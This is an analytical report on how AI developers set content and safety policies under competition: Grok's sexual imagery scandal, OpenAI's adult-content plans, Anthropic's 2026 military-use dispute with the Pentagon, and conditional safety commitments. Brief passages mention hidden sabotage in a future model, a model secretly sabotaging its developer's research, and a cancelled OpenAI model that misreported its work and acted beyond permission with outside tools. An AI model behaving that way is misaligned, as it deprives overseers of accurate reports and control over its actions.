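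Downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first nineteen days of January than in the same days of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The app, which had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of free apps, entered the top ten. X's head of product said the network had its highest engagement ever over four days in early January, though he did not mention the images.

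These figures show that the scandal did not drive users away, at least at first, but not how many people came for sexual images. News coverage gave Grok enormous publicity, Musk was promoting a new model, and some people probably downloaded the app out of curiosity.

In June 2026, news sites reported that adult content accounted for most of Grok's traffic. All of these reports rely on one article by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt in The Information, a technology publication. According to the passage Gruber (2026) quotes, two recent xAI employees "estimated that well over half" of the traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult roleplay or similar activity. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) and many other reports repeated the estimate without adding a second source.

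Two insiders may well have known, and the estimate fits what the Post's sources described. But neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, has published a figure that could confirm it. Traffic is also a poor measure of customer numbers or revenue. Someone who generates fifty pictures in an evening creates far more traffic than someone who asks one question about tax, but may pay the same subscription.

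Herald Business, summarising the same article, reports that people were sending pornographic requests even to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper. It also reports that SpaceX told investors its models had made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, without saying how many were adult content. There is no public figure for revenue from adult content. Limiting image generation to subscribers gave people a reason to pay, but that does not show how many did.

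### Regulators, courts and app stores

Governments acted before any private gatekeeper did. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. California's attorney general, the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations the same month. Ofcom promised to treat the case as "a matter of the highest priority".

But the procedure is slow. Ofcom must gather evidence from the company. If it finds a breach, it issues a provisional decision and gives the company a chance to respond before making a final one. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation nine months after it began.

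Adding pornography to a chatbot can also bring it under Britain's Online Safety Act. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a law firm's note, explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with only one user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. Adding pornography matters less for a chatbot that searches the web, because the Act already covers it.

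The European Union has gone further and banned AI "nudification" tools, which remove clothes from pictures of real people. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the one it had. She argues that the Digital Services Act's existing requirement for large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks should have helped prevent the scandal.

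In the United States, people depicted in the images have sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product", then misled the public about its January restrictions. It cites published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and to treat words such as "teenage" as not necessarily meaning under age. Both states' lawsuits rely heavily on press investigations, so they do not independently confirm that reporting.

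xAI, which SpaceX has bought and renamed SpaceXSI, said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused its tools. It reports offenders to the police, and in July it sued a user. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after a report from X. Prosecuting users does not settle whether the company should have built a tool that would produce such images.

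Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, though only part of that is for complaints about Grok. Virginia would have to prove 200,000 violations to win $500 million. Even so, the lawsuits could cost far more than the $25,000 fine that film studios faced, and an AI company can't avoid them by resigning from a trade association.

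In its filing for a public share offering, SpaceX also warned investors that it might face limits on selling its products "through certain partners", and it listed "spicy" mode among the risks. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes another passage about losing access to whole countries, "which has occurred in the past". But Apple's store still carried Grok in January as the app climbed the rankings. In the payoff model, s (the share of outlets refusing the product) was low when demand was rising fastest.

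### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI began considering adult content before xAI had any companions. In May 2024, OpenAI's first model specification barred its models from writing erotica, but the company said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material for adults in suitable contexts. OpenAI relaxed the specification in February 2025. According to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, the new version permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of a move away from what OpenAI called "AI paternalism".

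In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer he was proud that the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He said OpenAI could do many things that would increase short-term growth or revenue but conflict with its long-term goals, and admitted that "sometimes we do get tempted". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December.

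Anti-pornography campaigners and the investor Mark Cuban criticized the announcement. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and thought parents would stop trusting ChatGPT. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman too compared the plan to R-rated films.

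OpenAI did not launch in December, while it worked on telling adults from children. In March 2026 it postponed the plan again, this time to concentrate on other improvements. Outside advisers had warned that users might become emotionally dependent on a sexual chatbot, and OpenAI's age checks had mistaken some minors for adults. According to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, the project had no launch date by September and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied.

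ChatGPT is therefore stricter than OpenAI's own usage policy, which has no general ban on explicit material for adults.

### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

The plan depends on knowing who is an adult. OpenAI's system estimates whether each user is over 18. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for minors. Adults who get that version can switch by proving their age.

A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are children. If the system mistakes 5% of the children for adults, 500,000 children can reach the erotica. A more cautious system might miss only 1% of the children, or 100,000. But it may also mistake 10% of the adults for children, and then 9 million adults have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. Many will not want to show an identity document to a company that also stores their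 conversations.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it restricts romantic and sexual conversation, along with content about suicide and self-harm. It is also not supposed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI applies these rules automatically to every user under 18 it can detect. The launch followed lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for suicides (CNA, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure*, 2026).

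Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens and called it an "unacceptable risk" to teenagers. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes. He said parents would expect the chatbot to warn them if their child was in trouble, avoid acting like a friend, and help with learning instead of doing the homework. His testers found it much the same as the ordinary ChatGPT on all three.

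The results weaken the case for launching adult content soon, because OpenAI's plan depends on having different versions for adults and teenagers, and the testers found that the teenage version wasn't different enough. The results do not show how often a teenager could get a sexual conversation, since none of those three promises concerns erotica.

### The case for adult access

Written erotica is legal for adults in most countries, and a story about invented people, unlike a faked nude of a real woman, has no victim. A ban also affects people who aren't looking for pornography, such as novelists or adults with questions about sex. Hollywood's Production Code kept homosexuality off the screen for decades in the name of decency, and a cautious AI developer could make similar mistakes with a filter that flags every mention of sex as dangerous.

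Demand also remains when a lab refuses to meet it. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that AI services for adults had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Adults who can't get sexual content from ChatGPT can use one of these services, some of which are probably less careful than OpenAI would be, or run an open-weight model at home with no safeguards.

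Opponents reply that a chatbot, unlike a film or a book, answers, remembers and can adapt to a lonely person. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. But adults may reasonably want some of what OpenAI removes for teenagers, including explicit content.

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating sexual content with emotional manipulation. The instructions for Ani to be jealous and possessive would be a bad idea even in a chatbot that never mentioned sex, and a model can write an explicit story without pretending to love the reader. A developer could allow explicit stories while forbidding the model from pretending to love its users. That would address the strongest concern about adults, but it wouldn't protect children who get past the age check.

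### Competition or principle

There is strong evidence that xAI had a commercial motive. Musk wanted more users and more of their time, and xAI changed its training to allow sexual content and wrote Ani's instructions to keep people talking. Musk's dislike of restrictions may well be sincere, and he sold Grok as an unfiltered chatbot from the beginning, but a belief in free expression doesn't explain why Ani would act jealous when a user's attention wanders.

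OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, gave Nolan an outsider's informed opinion. She said the company had seen strong demand and might be trying to keep its own users while attracting others from companion services such as Replika. She also thought the very public announcement was a signal to users who had been asking for more freedom. Some had protested that summer when OpenAI replaced a model they had grown attached to. Their petition got almost 6,000 signatures, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

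The dates partly support OpenAI's own explanation. It raised the idea in 2024 and loosened its specification in February 2025, five months before Ani appeared, so xAI's companions cannot have caused either step. But companion apps were already popular by then, and OpenAI could see that people wanted them. Altman's remarks in August and October do not flatly contradict each other, since a company can allow erotica on request without building a sexual character to sell it. Still, xAI's companions were new, while the principle of treating adults as adults had not changed in those two months. A promise with a date gave adults who wanted such content a reason to wait for ChatGPT instead of trying Grok.

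The delays are the best evidence that competition was not decisive. OpenAI postponed its plan in March, after Grok's downloads had jumped. Both companies could have been acting in their own interests. Suppose an established chatbot earns 100 a year, and erotica would add 5 but carry a one in ten chance of a scandal costing 60. The expected loss of 6 is more than the gain, so it waits. A newcomer earning 5 a year would gain another 5 from sexual content. Even if the same scandal destroyed its whole business of 10, the expected loss would be only 1, so it goes ahead.

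Lawsuits, age-checking errors and a public warning from its own advisers all increase the established company's risk. OpenAI may also have delayed because it was worried about harming people. Either reason would have led to much the same behavior, so we can't tell from the delay alone which mattered more.

### Microsoft and Character.AI

In October 2025, a week after Altman's promise, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would not build chatbots for erotica. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which have little use for a sexual chatbot and could be embarrassed by one, so refusing probably cost it few sales. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI and would share in any profit from OpenAI's erotica.

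Character.AI had more to lose from restricting its chatbot, because its users talk to invented characters, often for hours, and teenagers were among its keenest customers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the characters. Parents had sued it over teenagers' suicides, and American regulators and legislators were looking at companion chatbots. The company gave up part of its audience while rivals such as Grok were still competing for it, which suggests that legal pressure can outweigh competition even for a firm whose whole business is companionship. However, adults could still talk to the characters as before.

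## Military use: a buyer's pressure on usage policies

Military work comes from one large buyer, whereas a developer that bans erotica loses individual customers, most of whom it never hears from. A large buyer can tell a developer to drop a rule and turn to a rival if it refuses, as the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) did to Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI and Google had by then relaxed their rules on military work without any public ultimatum.

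### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. On 10 January, OpenAI removed the general ban on military use in a rewritten policy that still prohibited customers from harming people or developing or using weapons. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easier to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason better explains why OpenAI removed the ban, because it could have simplified the policy without doing so.

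In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, it replaced that promise with a commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change in a blog post by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

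They were describing rivalry between countries, but Google's commercial rivals were also moving into defence. In the last two months of 2024, Meta exempted American security agencies from its ban on military uses of Llama, Anthropic began offering Claude to defence agencies through the software company Palantir, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Without the change, Google would have been giving up a market that its competitors were entering, though it did not tie the change to a particular contract in its explanation.

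### The two uses Anthropic refused

The best account of the 2026 dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a looser policy than Anthropic gave its ordinary customers. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

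That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to choose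 and attack targets without a human. He had offered to work with the department on improving the models' reliability, and said it had not accepted.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but still insisted on "all lawful purposes" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful uses to allow. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps that control. For example, Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

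Such a call in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. But Michael was describing how the department could get an exception to a ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its two limits. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

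Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

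Anthropic refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He issued the formal designation on 3 March. Yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

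### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", its operational requirements, and established safety procedures. OpenAI had accepted the wording that Anthropic refused, but said the agreement still protected three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

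The weapons clause bars using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where a law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive that the contract cites regulates autonomous weapons and requires testing, but does not ban them. The clause would not stop the department from using OpenAI's model to direct a weapon that it could lawfully operate without human control. Anthropic's ban had no such exception.

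The first version of the surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law, and did not mention the commercial data that Amodei was worried about. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the department added stronger wording on 2 March, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the new text could still allow the system to be used on information about Americans that the department gathers while watching foreigners. The department also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week had raised more doubts about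 how far it would go to please the government.

OpenAI says a future change in the law could not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. In the clauses OpenAI published, only the weapons directive has a date that identifies a particular version.

OpenAI's technical safeguards give it a way to notice violations, which a usage policy alone does not. Its models run only in the cloud, so the department cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances follow the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. The cloud-only restriction is an obstacle to such weapons where an enemy can jam communications, but a remote model could still choose targets for a weapon with a data link.

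The filters could also conflict with the contract. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over them, but the department may use the system for any lawful purpose. No published clause determines who prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though his company had just lost this customer to OpenAI.

Less is known about xAI's terms. The press reported in February that the company had agreed to let the department use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. xAI had less to give up than Anthropic, since xAI's general usage policy has no separate rule on conventional weapons. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a lawsuit to describe close relationships between the military and all four companies, including Google and Anthropic.

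### What a developer can see

Anthropic's two bans were stricter than OpenAI's clauses, but it had almost no way to check whether the department obeyed them. Lin found that Anthropic's policy limited the department only by contract. The version of Claude for government customers, Claude Gov, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores or the requests. Once the department has a model running, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards into its models. Training can make a model less likely to help with a forbidden task, but it does not help Anthropic detect attempts.

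| | Anthropic's terms for the department | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bans mass surveillance of Americans | Bans intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
| Autonomous weapons | Bans lethal autonomous warfare | Bans independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| What the developer can see | Neither requests nor risk scores | OpenAI says its filters and cleared staff let it verify compliance |
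| What it can do about a breach | Rely on the contract | Change its filters or end the contract |

Anthropic would therefore have to learn of a forbidden use from someone else, such as a contractor or the press. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. According to Lin, the record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

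OpenAI may be able to see more, but its claim is hard to test because the work is classified. Outsiders cannot find out how many requests its filters flag or what happens after that.

### The courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the department in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

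The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It later conceded that Anthropic had no access to models already in use, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Lin noted that the department tests every new model before using it. She also noted that the government admitted Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left officials' distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

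On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and shared Hegseth's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down and ruin an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

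The majority's fear has some basis, because testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a future model, but it applies to every supplier. The department evidently trusted OpenAI to keep control of filters that it can update while the department is using its models. That control gives OpenAI a more direct way to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had.

The two rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and with the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the appeals court's ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent,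 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned similar rulings three times since 2018.

A win for Anthropic would not restore its two limits. Even Lin said the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and her order did not require it to use Claude.

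### Did refusing cost Anthropic business?

Anthropic lost most of its work for the department. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete. More than a hundred companies also asked Anthropic what the blacklisting meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

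Reuters reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but the figure in Lin's order is a forecast. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions". Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month. The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because they described a period when the injunction protected the company.

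Ordinary users rewarded the refusal, at least for a while. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate in the days after OpenAI's announcement, while American downloads of Claude rose sharply. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular app in Apple's store. These figures don't measure how many people kept using Claude or paid for it. But The Decoder reports that the pressure led OpenAI to publish details of its contract, and within days it had obtained the stronger surveillance clause. Public criticism therefore did more to tighten the limits on military use than either court has.

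Employees had less visible effect than in 2018. More than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to set limits like Anthropic's on military use of its Gemini models. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Neither effort is known to have changed a contract.

### A rival's offer and a government's threat

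If the department had bought from OpenAI instead, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. That would have been ordinary competition, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The measures of 27 February, which a competitor could not have imposed, put at least ten times as much at risk by Anthropic's estimate, because they also affected customers who had no part in the dispute.

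In the film and comics cases, officials threatened the whole industry with laws if producers did not become stricter, so pL (the expected cost of legislation) in the payoff model was a reason to keep a code. In 2026 the government instead punished one company for keeping its rules, which gave other developers a reason to abandon theirs. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

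Competition still made the department's position much stronger. The department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and Hegseth mentioned his other vendors when he demanded that the company drop the restrictions. Without a comparable model from another vendor, he would have had to keep accepting them or try to use the Defense Production Act, which might have led to a long court fight over a model the military was already relying on.

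OpenAI's conduct only partly fits a race to the bottom. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms. It also kept some limits of its own. But it supplied the department on the day Anthropic was being punished for refusing, which reduced what the military lost by punishing Anthropic. Anthropic kept both of its bans, but most of what the department does with AI now depends instead on the law and on what other developers have agreed to.

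## Safety promises that depend on what competitors do

A release commitment is a developer's promise not to train or release a model without stated safeguards. It restricts the developer rather than its customers, and it covers dangers such as biological weapons rather than permitted content. Several developers have also written down what they may do if a competitor takes less care.

### What a release commitment requires

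Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised that if a new model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay the release until it had stronger ones. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

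OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. METR, an AI safety non-profit, later counted twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds as the first shared feature. These are levels of ability at which a model would need new safeguards.

A promise to hold back a model can cost a developer far more revenue than a ban on erotica. The ban turns away only one kind of customer, but a developer that holds back its best model has nothing new to offer anyone while its rivals keep releasing theirs.

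In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that the fact that other companies' models "pose a catastrophic risk does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

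### The clauses about competitors

Anthropic softened this position in October 2024 by adding a footnote. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the footnote, which was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It applies if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so puts the world at serious risk. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

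OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. A group of OpenAI's safety managers advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders decide.

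Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers its competitors whenever it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release, rather than through a separate emergency clause. One factor is whether other public models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", in which case Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker protection against model theft if that protection matches what other developers use for similar models.

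OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because OpenAI has promised to announce when it uses the clause. Google's passage on accepting risk doesn't require an announcement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a decision without anyone outside Google knowing.

All three clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. If attackers needed only one unprotected model to build a weapon, and a careless developer had already released one, a second unprotected model would add no risk. Safeguards on the second model would inconvenience honest users without stopping any attackers.

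That reasoning is sound for one company at one moment. But once five developers have dropped their safeguards, none of them can reduce the risk by restoring its own, because attackers can still use the other four models. The reasoning also works better for misuse than for accidents, since a model that secretly sabotages its own developer's research is a new danger whatever other companies have released. Google's framework reflects this difference by leaving competitors' releases out of the factors it lists for judging deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research.

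Comics editors made much the same argument in the 1980s by pointing to what a competitor had already published, but the AI developers have written it into their rules in advance.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy publicly committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. If Anthropic could not protect such a model properly, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was theft, delete it. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

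Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each level of safeguards before it built models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes and did not mention competitors.

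Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the old structure with one that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons in the first group. It moved the demanding safeguards for more powerful models to the second, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic thus dropped its promise to stop if it could not make a future model safe enough, whatever its competitors did.

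Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use the same day. Anthropic's limits on military use were in a separate policy, and the company did not mention the dispute in its published reasons for the revision.

Anthropic replaced it with promises that depend on what its competitors do. Most of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

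| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
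| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has or will soon have such a model, with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic lists only the first three situations. The fourth follows from what those three leave out, and it is where competition would put the most pressure on safety. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, without committing to it.

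Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report on its models' dangers and safeguards every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. A separate roadmap sets public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

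Later versions of the policy strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped giving the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The policy gives no outsider the power to punish a breach, so enforcement depends heavily on employees raising the alarm.

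### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes Anthropic more bluntly doubting "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

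Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

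Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition left Anthropic no choice. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone, at what it called reasonable cost. But competition does explain why an impossible standard was such a problem, since a developer with no rivals could wait until it knew how to meet the standard.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was making commitments it could not back out of. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic could have made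 the policy openly conditional from the start, and called the switch to a conditional policy "massive".

The earlier texts support the commenter more than Karnofsky. The 2023 version explicitly ruled out competitors' models as an excuse, and its emergency exception was far narrower than the warning Karnofsky describes. That warning was in the policy from October 2024, but only in a footnote, while the opening summary made an unconditional promise. Before 2026, a careless competitor might have justified an exception, whereas Anthropic now promises to delay only if its competitors are careful or far behind.

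The research institute GovAI took a middle position. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

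A developer can also relax its safety practices without changing its published rules. Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to the same competitive pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release.

### Two models that developers held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Pearl reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (2026) that the model was less lazy than earlier ones but also less honest about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily.

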